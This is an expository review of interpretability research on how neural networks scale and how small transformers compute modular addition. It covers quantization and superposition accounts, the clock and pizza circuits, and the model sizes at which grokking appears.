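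They tested this on a hierarchical parity task, in which a "child" subtask combines the result of a "parent" subtask with a parity of its own. When the child appeared in the training data 1.1 times as often as the parent, networks learned the parent first, and their losses were consistent with a solution that reuses it. When the child appeared five times as often, most networks learned the child first, apparently by a direct shortcut, although the target functions were the same. Two language models trained on different mixtures of text could therefore perform the same task with different circuits, even if both learn in discrete units.

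Minniti and colleagues also tried to recover quanta from a three-layer transformer that turns digits into English number names ("346" into "three hundred forty six"). They grouped predictions that improved together over the whole of training. They stopped when a further group explained less than 3% of the variation, which gave 13 candidate units, and used 22 in a finer analysis. A reconstruction from the 13, with about 36% of the transformer's parameters, gave the same top answer as the transformer in 84.7% of predictions. This is better evidence than clusters of similar gradients, because one can run the reconstruction and compare its output. The number of units still depends on a threshold, and they leave open whether the same units would appear in another training run. They did not apply the method to language models.

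### Whether the frequencies are as assumed

The quantization model needs skill frequencies to follow a power law, but there is no agreed list of skills to count. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) shows how one could derive a scaling law from word frequencies, which are much better known. The derivation goes from word frequencies to the growth of vocabulary in longer texts, then to the growth of entropy (unpredictability) in longer blocks of text, and finally to the scaling law. Each step needs explicit assumptions. The derivation gives a reason to expect power laws from language without requiring networks to learn in discrete units.

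In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the exponent for data from two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. With no adjustable constants, their formula closely matched the loss curves of GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models that they trained on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. The theory covers only models limited by data, not those limited by parameters. But it gets the right exponent there without counting skills, so a correct exponent is poor evidence for any particular account of a network's internal structure.

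### Superposition

The rival explanation starts from how networks store information. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that a network represents as a direction in its running vector. If all these directions had to be at right angles, a vector of width 1,000 could hold only 1,000 features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition.

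Their toy network compresses a list of feature values x into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct the list. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) gives the formula as

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where each column of W is the direction of one feature, b is an adjustable offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The directions sometimes form regular polygons. Take five features in two dimensions, arranged as a pentagon with 72° between neighbours. If feature 1 alone is active with a value of 1, its two neighbours each receive cos 72° ≈ 0.31 and the other two receive −0.81. ReLU removes the negative values, and an offset of −0.31 removes the false signals at the neighbours, which leaves feature 1 at 0.69. But if features 1 and 3 are active together, they cancel each other out, and the reconstruction shows only feature 2, which lies between them and was never active. Superposition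 thus pays only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

The toy network's loss is a squared error, so interference between two features grows with the square of their overlap (the cosine of the angle between their directions). In a network of width m, a feature's direction has m components whose squares add up to 1. If the direction is random, these squares are equal on average, so its squared overlap with any fixed direction averages 1/m. A typical overlap is therefore about 1/√m, or 0.1 at a width of 100 and 0.05 at a width of 400.

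Training can arrange directions better than chance, but not by much when features greatly outnumber dimensions. However one arranges ν directions in m dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))).

For 50,000 directions and a width of 1,000, this is 0.0313, compared with 0.0316 for 1/√m. In either case, doubling the width roughly halves the squared overlap. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) repeated the toy experiment, widening the network from 5 to 20 dimensions, and found that interference fell roughly five-fold, close to the four-fold drop that 1/m predicts.

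### Loss as interference

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used this geometry to explain scaling laws. They trained toy networks with widths from 8 to 1,024 on 10,240 features of unequal frequency, and controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay. Ordinary weight decay shrank the vectors for rare features to zero, so the network kept about as many features as it had dimensions. A reversed version pulled every vector towards a length of 1, so the network kept all the features.

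With little superposition, the loss came from the features the network did not represent. This matches the calculation by Michaud and colleagues, with features in place of quanta, and the loss followed a power law only when the feature frequencies did. With strong superposition, the loss came from interference, and it fell roughly as 1/m whether the frequencies declined exponentially (fitted exponent 1.01), linearly (0.89) or as a power law (1.0). Very unequal frequencies are an exception. In further runs where frequency fell with rank as k^−(1+α), the exponent rose above 1 once α exceeded about 0.5, because the network gave frequent features more room and crowded the rare ones together.

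Liu and colleagues studied real language models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each vocabulary token as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix as that feature's direction. Every token had a row of substantial length, although the vocabularies are much larger than the model widths, and the mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. They also measured the loss on four collections of text. After they subtracted a separate floor for each combination of family and collection, the remaining loss fell as m^−0.91. The Chinchilla models' parameter count grows as about m^2.5, so their fitted scaling law implies a similar exponent of 0.88. Token frequencies declined with an exponent near 1, so α is close to zero, well within the range where the 1/m rule should hold.

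These results show that 1/m scaling is possible in real models, but they are weaker evidence that interference causes it. Random directions also have squared overlaps of 1/m, so finding this pattern in the unembedding matrix tells us little about what training did. The matrix also has a row for each token in every model with a given vocabulary, so tokens almost unavoidably persist as features across sizes. It doesn't follow that a small model represents the rarer, more abstract features that a large one does.

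Depth is a further complication, because wider models in these families also have more layers, while the toy network has no attention layers. Kaplan's 6-layer network was about 2.7 times as wide as the 48-layer one, so by the 1/m rule interference should have added much less to its loss. Yet the two performed almost equally well, so something else must have offset most of the shallow network's gain from width. Liu and colleagues allow for this by adding a separate loss for processing in the layers. They argue that developers choose model shapes that balance the two losses, so that both decline at a similar rate, but they don't derive the rate for depth.

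### What each theory implies for circuits

If the quantization model is right, a larger model keeps the small model's circuits and adds others that are needed less often. The two models should use the same algorithm for any task both can perform, though the theory doesn't specify which heads carry it out, how many there are or how the internal vectors are arranged. The theory also predicts that the time needed to learn a quantum depends on its frequency and not on N, so models of different sizes should acquire the same skill after similar amounts of training. The Pythia models roughly do this for several tasks. Abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models would be quanta that the smaller ones had not learned.

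In the superposition account, a larger model keeps the same features, but their directions overlap less. This change in geometry does not imply anything about algorithms, although Elhage and colleagues did show that a small network can compute with features in superposition. Some components of a small model's circuit may exist only to suppress interference, and a wider model might not need them. If so, the circuit would become simpler as the model grew, even though its main steps stayed the same. This remains a conjecture because Liu and colleagues did not examine circuits.

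| Observation | Quantization model | Strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| A rare feature in a small model | Absent | Present, but overlapping with others |
| Loss on a task that needs one rare skill, as models grow | Drops at a particular size | Declines gradually |
| Exponent for width when feature frequencies change | Changes with them | Stays near 1 unless frequencies are very unequal |

More than one of the theories can be true at once. A model could represent every token in superposition and still lack the circuit for long division, so part of its loss would come from interference and part from missing skills. It would be useful to know which part shrinks when N grows.

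The most direct test would start with a skill that a large model has and a small one lacks. Researchers would search the small model's running vectors for the features the skill requires and, if they found them, subtract the contributions of overlapping features. If the small model then gave the right answers, it already had the circuit, and interference had obscured it. Finding the features without restoring the answers would be much weaker evidence, because a network can represent a property without having a circuit that uses it.

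Another test varies width and the frequencies in the training data while holding depth fixed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, recommends testing whether interference predicts the loss when width or feature statistics change. Similar experiments on small networks have produced opposite results. Minniti and colleagues trained networks of ten widths on their hierarchical parity task, using three frequency distributions. The exponents changed with the frequencies and were within 6% of the quantization model's predictions. In the strongly superposed networks of Liu and colleagues, the exponents stayed near 1 over a wide range of frequencies. The parity networks had to compute something different for each subtask, while Liu's networks only had to store and retrieve values, so each theory's predictions held on the kind of task it describes. Predicting text requires both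 computation and storage, and training language models of several widths on text with controlled statistics would show which of these limits them.

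## The circuit that small networks learn for modular addition

Modular addition is a good test case for comparing circuits because a network has to compute answers for pairs of numbers it has not seen, and the task is small enough for researchers to trace the whole computation. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* for a one-layer transformer with a width of 128, four attention heads and 512 neurons. It has about 200,000 weights outside the embeddings. The input has the form "a b =", where a and b are integers from 0 to 112, and the correct output is a + b modulo 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. After about 10,000 passes through this training set, it also answered nearly all the other pairs correctly.

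### Adding numbers as angles

Nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4, but during training the network arranges the numbers around circles. On a circle of frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p, where p is the modulus (here 113). With k = 1 the numbers are in order, as on a clock face, and with k = 2 each step is twice as large, so the sequence goes around the circle twice. Adding p to a number adds k full turns to its angle, which leaves its position unchanged, so adding the angles of a and b gives the angle of their modular sum.

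Writing w for 2πk/p, the algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding matrix turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these values according to the angle-addition identities: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). The values for c are fixed weights, so this takes only a weighted sum.
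4. The network adds up the results for several frequencies, and the total is the logit of c.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. The correct answer c makes a + b − c a multiple of p, so its cosine is 1 at every frequency.

For example, when p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the sum is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. At frequency 1, consecutive numbers are 51.4° apart on the circle, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Their angles add up to 462.9°, which is 102.9° after subtracting a full turn, the position of 2. The next table gives cos(2πk(9−c)/7) for each candidate answer c.

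| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

The wrong answers all get the same total because 1, 2 and 3 are the only distinct nonzero frequencies for a modulus of 7 (frequency 4 gives the same cosines as 3, 5 the same as 2, and 6 the same as 1). For any wrong answer, the cosines for k = 0 to 6 add up to zero. The cosine for k = 0 is 1, and the other six form three pairs of equal values, so the three in the table, one from each pair, must add up to −0.5.

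### Why a large modulus needs several frequencies

With p = 7, frequency 1 alone would be enough to pick out the right answer, which scores 1 against 0.62 for its neighbours. With p = 113, the neighbours score 0.998. A network could magnify this tiny difference with very large weights, but weight decay penalises those. Any other single frequency has the same problem with different numbers. At frequency 14, the numbers that differ from the right answer by 8 sit next to it on the circle and also score 0.998.

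Combining frequencies solves the problem because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency usually scores badly at another. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with frequencies their network used. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so the two scores nearly cancel. An answer that is off by 16 scores 0.994 and 0.961 at those frequencies, but it scores well below zero at frequency 52, so its total across all three is less than half the right answer's total of 3.

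The number of frequencies needed grows very slowly with the modulus. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proves that m randomly chosen frequencies separate the right answer from every wrong one by more than δm, with a probability of at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For p = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the right side is 3.9, so four frequencies are enough. A modulus a thousand times larger needs only ten frequencies. In the paper's experiments, which covered moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies the networks learned grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

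The number of frequencies also depends on the architecture. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn every available frequency, about p/2. Adding either a trainable embedding or another hidden layer reduces this to a handful, and the paper does not explain why. Two networks can therefore both add angles but differ greatly in how many frequencies they use, which matters when comparing a shallow network with a deeper one.

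### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

Nanda and colleagues first used a Fourier transform to split the embedding matrix into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong, and later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights from the neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of these five "key frequencies", and the remainder was less than 0.55% of the weights' total size. Along the direction for each wave, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' combined output.

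A close match doesn't prove that the network relies on these waves, so the researchers changed the network and measured its loss on pairs it had not trained on.

| Change to the trained network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with single-frequency formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' output | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
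| Remove the ten directions from the neurons' output | 5.27 |

A uniform guess would produce a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than guessing uniformly. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the key frequencies improved the network's performance, so they are sufficient as well as necessary, and the rest appears to have been leftover noise.

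The same tests gave the same result for four more networks that differed only in their random starting point. Each used three or four key frequencies, and the frequencies varied between networks. By the earlier definitions, all the networks learned the same algorithm with different numbers of frequencies.

All the ablations in the table act on the neurons or the logits. They are strong evidence that the output has the form cos(w(a+b−c)), but weaker evidence for how the network computes the products in step 2. The later dispute over this circuit is about that step.

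### How the circuit forms during training

Because they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could also follow the circuit through training with two measures. They computed a "restricted loss" after deleting everything but the key frequencies from the logits, and an "excluded loss" on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. The restricted loss should be low if the network has the circuit. The excluded loss should be low if the network relies on memorised pairs, because memorisation spreads over all frequencies and losing five of them hardly affects it.

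During the first 1,400 passes, the training loss and the excluded loss fell together while the restricted loss stayed high, so the network was memorising. From then until about pass 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses barely moved, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, so the network's answers on the training pairs increasingly depended on the key frequencies. Test loss dropped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the total size of the weights also fell sharply. The circuit had therefore formed well before test accuracy jumped.

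Test accuracy stayed low in the meantime because the memorised solution was still active. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes this solution as adding noise that hampers the general algorithm until the network removes it. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, test accuracy rose earlier than in the intact network. They attribute the removal of the memorised solution to weight decay, because the circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does. Their networks did not grok on this task without weight decay or another form of regularisation. With enough training data, the delay in test accuracy disappeared.

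He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trace the choice of these five frequencies to the random initial weights. At the start, every neuron contains a mixture of all frequencies. Their analysis shows that the frequency that starts out strongest and has the best-aligned input and output waves grows exponentially faster than the others, until it is the only one left in the neuron. This explains why Nanda's five runs ended up with different frequencies. However, the proofs concern networks with a single hidden layer and no attention, and He and colleagues made most of their observations on networks trained on the complete table of sums, where there can be no delay between memorisation and generalisation. For training on part of the table, they describe memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation, in which weight decay removes the noise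 and sharpens the waves.

The circular arrangement also becomes more distinct when the network generalises. Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, measured this without assuming any frequencies. They treated the embeddings as a cloud of points, joined all points closer together than some distance, and increased that distance step by step. If the points lie around a loop, a hole appears and survives over a wide range of distances. In two-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 197, the longest-lived hole survived over a range of about 0.08 during memorisation and 0.20 to 0.25 after generalisation. The increase coincided with the rise in test accuracy, at around step 15,000 to 20,000 for networks trained on 30% of the pairs and 35,000 to 45,000 for those trained on 20%. The researchers saw the same pattern with moduli of 113 and 149 and in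 networks without attention. When they scrambled 20% or more of the training labels, the networks failed to generalise within 60,000 steps and the pattern disappeared.

This is consistent with the gradual formation that Nanda and colleagues found, because the two measures respond to different things. Restricted loss keeps only the key frequencies, so it can detect a weak circle under a lot of noise. The size of the hole depends on the unfiltered embeddings, where noise hides the hole until the network removes that noise. Nanda and colleagues likewise saw the embeddings become much more concentrated on a few frequencies only during the final stage.

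A network that uses five frequencies has five circles, yet Tang and colleagues found one dominant loop. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) offers an explanation, in which the embedding traces a single closed helix. As the input *a* increases from 0 to *p*, the embedding moves around all the circles at once, at different speeds, and returns to its starting point. The paper argues that this shape follows from addition being commutative and associative, once a network has learned both properties well enough. The argument assumes that the embeddings already lie on a continuous closed curve, so it explains the loop's shape better than why there is a loop.

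### The pizza procedure

Circular embeddings alone don't establish how the network computes the sum. Zhong and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, an ordinary one and a version with constant attention weights. The constant version can only add the embeddings of a and b before they reach the neurons and can't use attention to multiply them, yet it also learned the task perfectly. The researchers called the angle-adding procedure the Clock and proposed that the constant version uses a different one, which they called the Pizza.

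The pizza procedure starts from the average of the two points on the circle. Its coordinates are

½(cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) × cos(w(a+b)/2),

½(sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) × sin(w(a+b)/2).

The average therefore lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre at the angle w(a+b)/2. All pairs with the same sum share this line, and the regions around the different lines look like slices of a pizza. But the factor cos(w(a−b)/2) can be negative, which puts the point on the opposite side of the centre, so the network has to treat both sides alike. Absolute values do this, and the neurons can produce them easily, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t then doubles the angle from w(a+b)/2 to w(a+b). At a single frequency, the two procedures score a candidate c as follows:

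Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

Because of the extra factor, the pizza network's score for the right answer depends on how far apart a and b are. In the example with p = 7, the right answer to 5 + 4 scores 3 with the clock but 0.90 + 0.62 + 0.22 = 1.75 with the pizza, where the best wrong answer scores 0.22. For 1 + 1, which has the same answer, the factor is 1 at every frequency, so the right answer scores 3 in both procedures. The worst case is a pair of opposite numbers. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 average to the centre of the circle, and so do 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. The network needs additional frequencies to make up for these failures.

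Zhong and colleagues used this dependence to tell the procedures apart. Their "distance irrelevance" is the variation in the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by its variation over all pairs. A value near 0 means the difference determines the score, as in the pizza. They also compared the effects of small changes to the two embeddings. In the pizza only the sum of the embeddings matters, so the same small change to either one has the same effect, whereas in the clock the effect of changing a's embedding depends on b.

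| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Similarity of the effects of the two embeddings | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

When the researchers isolated one circle at a time in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the logits, and the clock formula explained about 75%. With a single circle, the network was only 32.8% accurate, and its errors occurred at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts.

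Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention to find where networks switch from one procedure to the other. At an attention rate of 0, all the attention weights are constant, and at 1 they are those of an ordinary transformer. Among one-layer networks with circular embeddings, those with low rates learned the pizza and those with high rates learned the clock. The rate at which the switch occurred rose almost linearly with network width, over widths from 32 to 512, so a network with a medium rate could use the clock when narrow and the pizza when wide. The researchers suggest that this is because each attention weight remains a single number in a wider network, while the linear layers gain capacity. If this trend continues, even an ordinary transformer would switch to the pizza at some width, but the experiments didn't include networks wide enough to show this.

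These comparisons leave out most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in the study that reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs had circular embeddings. For networks with two, three and four layers, the figures were 10%, 12% and 6%. The others had embeddings along a line or on more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out what these networks compute. The criterion was strict, since the four main components of the embeddings had to match pure waves almost perfectly, and many of the networks had weakened attention. Even so, the results, especially for deeper networks, qualify the impression from Nanda's five runs that training reliably produces clean circles.

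### Whether the two are one algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes that clocks and pizzas both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem can be used to find a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

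A prime modulus has no such exact sets, but the frequencies provide approximate ones. In the earlier table for 5 + 4 modulo 7, the candidates with positive scores are 1, 2 and 3 at frequency 1. At frequency 2 they are 2, 5 and 6, and at frequency 3 they are 0, 2 and 4. Only 2 is in every set. On this account, each group of neurons narrows down the candidates, and the output layer selects the one that is in every group's set. The extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks the scores from some groups but does not change which candidates score positively.

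The paper supports this with fits to individual neurons. In clocks, pizzas and networks without attention, the input to nearly every first-layer neuron was close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b of the same frequency. Replacing the neurons with such waves generally left accuracy at 100%. In the later layers of transformers, this worked only when the researchers also included waves in a + b. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, networks tended to learn frequencies that give exact sets. The fit to a single frequency also improved in wider networks because traces of a second frequency faded, so width seems to bring these neurons closer to the abstract description.

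The description is deliberately broad. It specifies that neurons of a few frequencies select overlapping sets of candidates but leaves open how the network computes those neurons. The paper accepts that pizza and clock circuits could compute them very differently, so it doesn't refute Zhong and colleagues.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a stronger claim: the clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, does not occur in practice. They consider all the neurons of one frequency together and ask what shape their inputs form over all pairs (a, b). Suppose that each neuron receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), with the same phase φ for both numbers. This expands to

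(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

Every neuron, whatever its phase, then depends only on the two sums in brackets. These are twice the coordinates of the pizza's average point, so the inputs form a disc. If the phases for a and b are independent, all four waves matter and the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring. Neither shape is the circle a clock would need, on which each point stands for a modular sum.

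The researchers tested this on Zhong's published networks. In the supposed clock network, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation in the inputs to the neurons of one frequency, and the points formed the same disc as in the pizza network. The researchers also trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair (a, b) each neuron responded to most. In both clock and pizza networks, the strongest responses clustered where a = b, as expected if the phases are equal. The distributions for these two types were about 0.02 apart on the researchers' distance measure, while each was about 0.1 from the distribution for a network without attention that adds the embeddings. In a network that received the two embeddings side by side, the points formed a torus instead of a disc.

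The mathematical part of this argument assumes that the input to each neuron is a wave in a plus a wave in b, which is the point most in dispute. Such an input contains no products of the two waves, so the assumption rules out a clock by definition. The argument therefore depends on how well the assumption fits real networks, and the discs in Zhong's networks are good evidence that it does. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also find that the output of both types of network depends on the distance between a and b. But by Zhong's measure, the dependence is far weaker in the network with ordinary attention, which has a distance irrelevance of 0.85, compared with 0.17 in the other. The presence of a disc in both networks does not by itself explain that difference.

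Nanda's original network may combine the clock and pizza algorithms. Two of its four attention heads multiplied waves in a by waves in b, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The remaining two heads attended to a and b in opposite amounts and copied nearly the same information, so together they added the two embeddings at all five frequencies. By this account, frequencies 14, 41 and 42 reached the neurons only as sums, and the neurons had to do the multiplication, as in the pizza algorithm. The network on which researchers based the description of the clock would then have multiplied in its attention heads at only two of its five frequencies. Zhong and colleagues allow for such hybrids.

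He and colleagues show in detail how neurons can get from sums to products. In their networks, each neuron receives a sum of waves with phase φ and has an output wave with phase 2φ. Within a frequency, the phases are spread evenly around the circle. Take neurons that square their input, as in the theoretical part of the study. One neuron contributes

(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ))² × cos(wc + 2φ)

to the score of c. Most of the terms in the expansion depend on φ and cancel out when one averages over all the neurons. What is left is

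cos²(w(a−b)/2) × cos(w(a+b−c)),

which is the pizza formula with a square in place of the absolute value. He and colleagues compare this cancellation to a majority vote, in which individually unreliable neurons give a reliable result together. The mechanism needs no multiplication by attention heads, and it explains why so many neurons share a frequency.

The dispute is mainly about the algorithm, one of the four ways in which circuits can differ. Nobody disputes that both types of circuit place the numbers on circles, or that the exact neurons and frequencies vary between runs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also disagree with Zhong about geometry, but only about the vectors that enter the neurons, not about the embeddings. Their evidence on that point is more direct, so the safest description at present is that small transformers mostly add the embeddings and compute the products in the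 neurons, though attention does some of the multiplication in certain networks.

If the two procedures are different algorithms, as Zhong and colleagues argue, widening a network can change its algorithm while the task, data and accuracy stay the same. If they are the same algorithm, the experiments show a gradual change in how strongly the output depends on a − b.

### The path of the weights during training

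All the geometry so far concerns vectors inside a network. The geometry of grokking can also mean the path that the weights take during training. One can think of a network's weights as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training moves this point.

*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) examined the paths that weights follow during training in two-layer transformers with about 290,000 weights. Xu trained the networks on half of all pairs for each of six operations modulo 97. They grokked addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b², reaching 90% test accuracy after 1,900 to 3,400 steps on average, but never got above 78% on a² + ab + b² or a³ + ab. Xu saved the attention weights every 100 steps and looked for the directions in which they had moved most. In the runs that grokked, a single direction accounted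 for 68% to 83% of the variation in each path, which Xu takes to mean that the movement is essentially one-dimensional.

Even a random walk in a space of very many dimensions has about 61% of its variation along one direction, because each position is close to the previous one. Xu found that the networks' paths were more concentrated than random walks by at least five standard deviations. However, networks without weight decay, which did not grok, also had fairly concentrated paths, so a dominant direction does not distinguish runs that grok from runs that don't.

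In the other half of the study, Xu measured curvature. Training on batch A and then batch B leads to the same point as training on B and then A if the slope is flat, but the order matters on a curved surface. Similarly, walking east and then north on a globe leads to a different place than walking north and then east. Xu's measure, which he calls the commutator defect, is the distance between the two end points divided by the lengths of the two steps.

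When networks grokked, this defect grew to between 10 and 1,000 times its level in the control runs. At the standard learning rate, the growth began 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy rose. Lower learning rates delayed grokking and lengthened this warning time proportionally more. Over a 300-fold range of learning rates, the warning time grew as the 1.27th power of the time to grokking, so in the slowest runs the defect began to rise within the first 5% of training. Using the defect to predict grokking would still produce false positives, because it also grew 30- to 50-fold on the two operations that the networks never learned.

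Xu also reports that the curvature lies almost entirely outside the directions in which the weights move. This is hard to interpret, because the main directions of the weights' path span at most a few dozen of the 290,000 dimensions, and any random vector would be almost perpendicular to so small a subspace. The path's directions captured only a tiny part of the curvature vectors, but still 1.8 to 2.9 times as much as random subspaces of the same size.

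When Xu suppressed the component of the weight updates perpendicular to the main path, networks no longer generalised, and stronger suppression had a stronger effect on all four learnable operations. Increasing the curvature had no effect. Xu concludes that movement away from the path is necessary for grokking but not sufficient. The necessity is unsurprising if the subspace is small, because suppression then blocks nearly every direction in which the network could learn. The null result for curvature is more informative, because it suggests that the rising defect accompanies the transition without causing it.

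Xu repeated the measurements with three random seeds and in a much slower setting, with three layers and about 570,000 steps before generalisation, and the main patterns held. He also links the transition to a change in the attention matrices, whose two strongest components are nearly equal in strength before grokking, until one dominates. These results describe the low-dimensional path that training takes to a solution. That path could end in a clock, a pizza or one of the non-circular networks, so finding a similar path in a larger model would not show that it had learned the same circuit. The defect has a practical advantage over restricted loss because it requires only gradients from two batches, while restricted loss requires researchers to know the circuit's key frequencies in advance.

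## How model size affects whether grokking happens

Whether a network groks modular arithmetic depends on its size as well as its data and weight decay. The smallest networks fail to learn the task, somewhat larger ones can generalise with no delay, and even larger ones memorise their training examples before they generalise. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured the sizes at which these changes occur and tried to predict them. They built on earlier work that treats grokking as a competition between memorising and generalising.

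### Earlier accounts of the competition

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, proposed that a network learns several patterns at different speeds, and that grokking occurs when training eventually favours a pattern that generalises well but is slower to learn than one that generalises badly. They argued that adding parameters should have much the same effect as adding training time. To test this, they trained two-layer transformers of many widths on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps. As width increased, test loss fell, rose steeply around the width at which networks could fit the training set, and then fell again. Training accuracy became nearly perfect at a smaller width than test accuracy did, which they called model-wise grokking.

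In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues proposed that training favours the slow, general solution because weight decay favours circuits that produce large logits from small weights. A memorising circuit needs more weight for every example it stores, while a general circuit handles new examples without changing, so the general circuit is more efficient above a critical dataset size.

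The delay also requires the network to learn the general circuit more slowly. Varma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in which each circuit was a fixed table of answers with an adjustable strength. The delay disappeared when both strengths grew at the same speed, and test loss never fell when the general circuit was less efficient. They also predicted two new effects and observed them in trained networks. A network that had already grokked lost its test accuracy when they continued training it on far fewer examples than the critical number. When the number of training examples was near the critical number, test accuracy rose late and only partially, to 83% in one run.

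According to Song and Ye, Huang and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis of this competition between circuits to different model and dataset sizes, including cases where a network partly generalises before it finishes memorising. None of this work predicted the size at which grokking begins.

### Memorisation time and generalisation time

Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers with one attention head on division modulo a prime p, using half of all valid pairs. They varied the width from 10 to 1,000 and kept the other settings fixed. For each size and prime, they measured two times in passes through the training data:

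- Generalisation time is the number of passes until the network gets 99% of the unseen pairs right.
- Memorisation time is the number of passes until a network of the same size gets 99% of its training examples right on an equally large dataset of random inputs and labels. Such data contain no rule, so the network can only memorise them.

They measured the grokking delay separately, on the division task, as the time between reaching 99% training accuracy and reaching 98% accuracy on unseen pairs. If the network reached the second threshold first, they set the delay to zero. They counted a model size as grokking consistently only if all ten runs, each with a different random seed, had a positive delay.

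Three regimes appeared as the networks grew. The smallest networks underfit, with both training and test accuracy staying low. Mid-sized networks took less time to generalise than to memorise, and they generalised immediately. Larger networks memorised about as fast as they generalised, or faster, and they grokked.

Grokking might begin once a network has enough capacity to memorise its training set. For p = 113, there are 113 × 112 = 12,656 valid pairs, and half of them (6,328) are used for training. Song and Ye count each label as one of 115 possible tokens (113 numbers and two symbols), so a random label takes log₂ 115 ≈ 6.85 bits to store and the whole set takes about 43,300 bits. In separate tests on random data, their transformers stored about 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, memorising the training set takes about 55,000 parameters, including embeddings, which corresponds to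 a width of 38. This figure is approximate because the largest network in the capacity tests had only about 21,000 parameters.

Networks well above this size can still generalise without delay, because memorising the labels can be slow even when a network has room for them. A network with about 113,500 parameters has twice the estimated capacity it needs, but in two long runs on random labels it took 10,416 and 11,724 passes to reach 99% accuracy. With 98,700 parameters, neither of two runs reached that level within 30,000 passes. The fitted formula for generalisation time gives only about 230 passes for the larger network, so a network of that size usually finds the general solution long before it could have memorised the examples. In Varma and colleagues' terms, there is no delay because the general circuit is no longer the slower one to learn.

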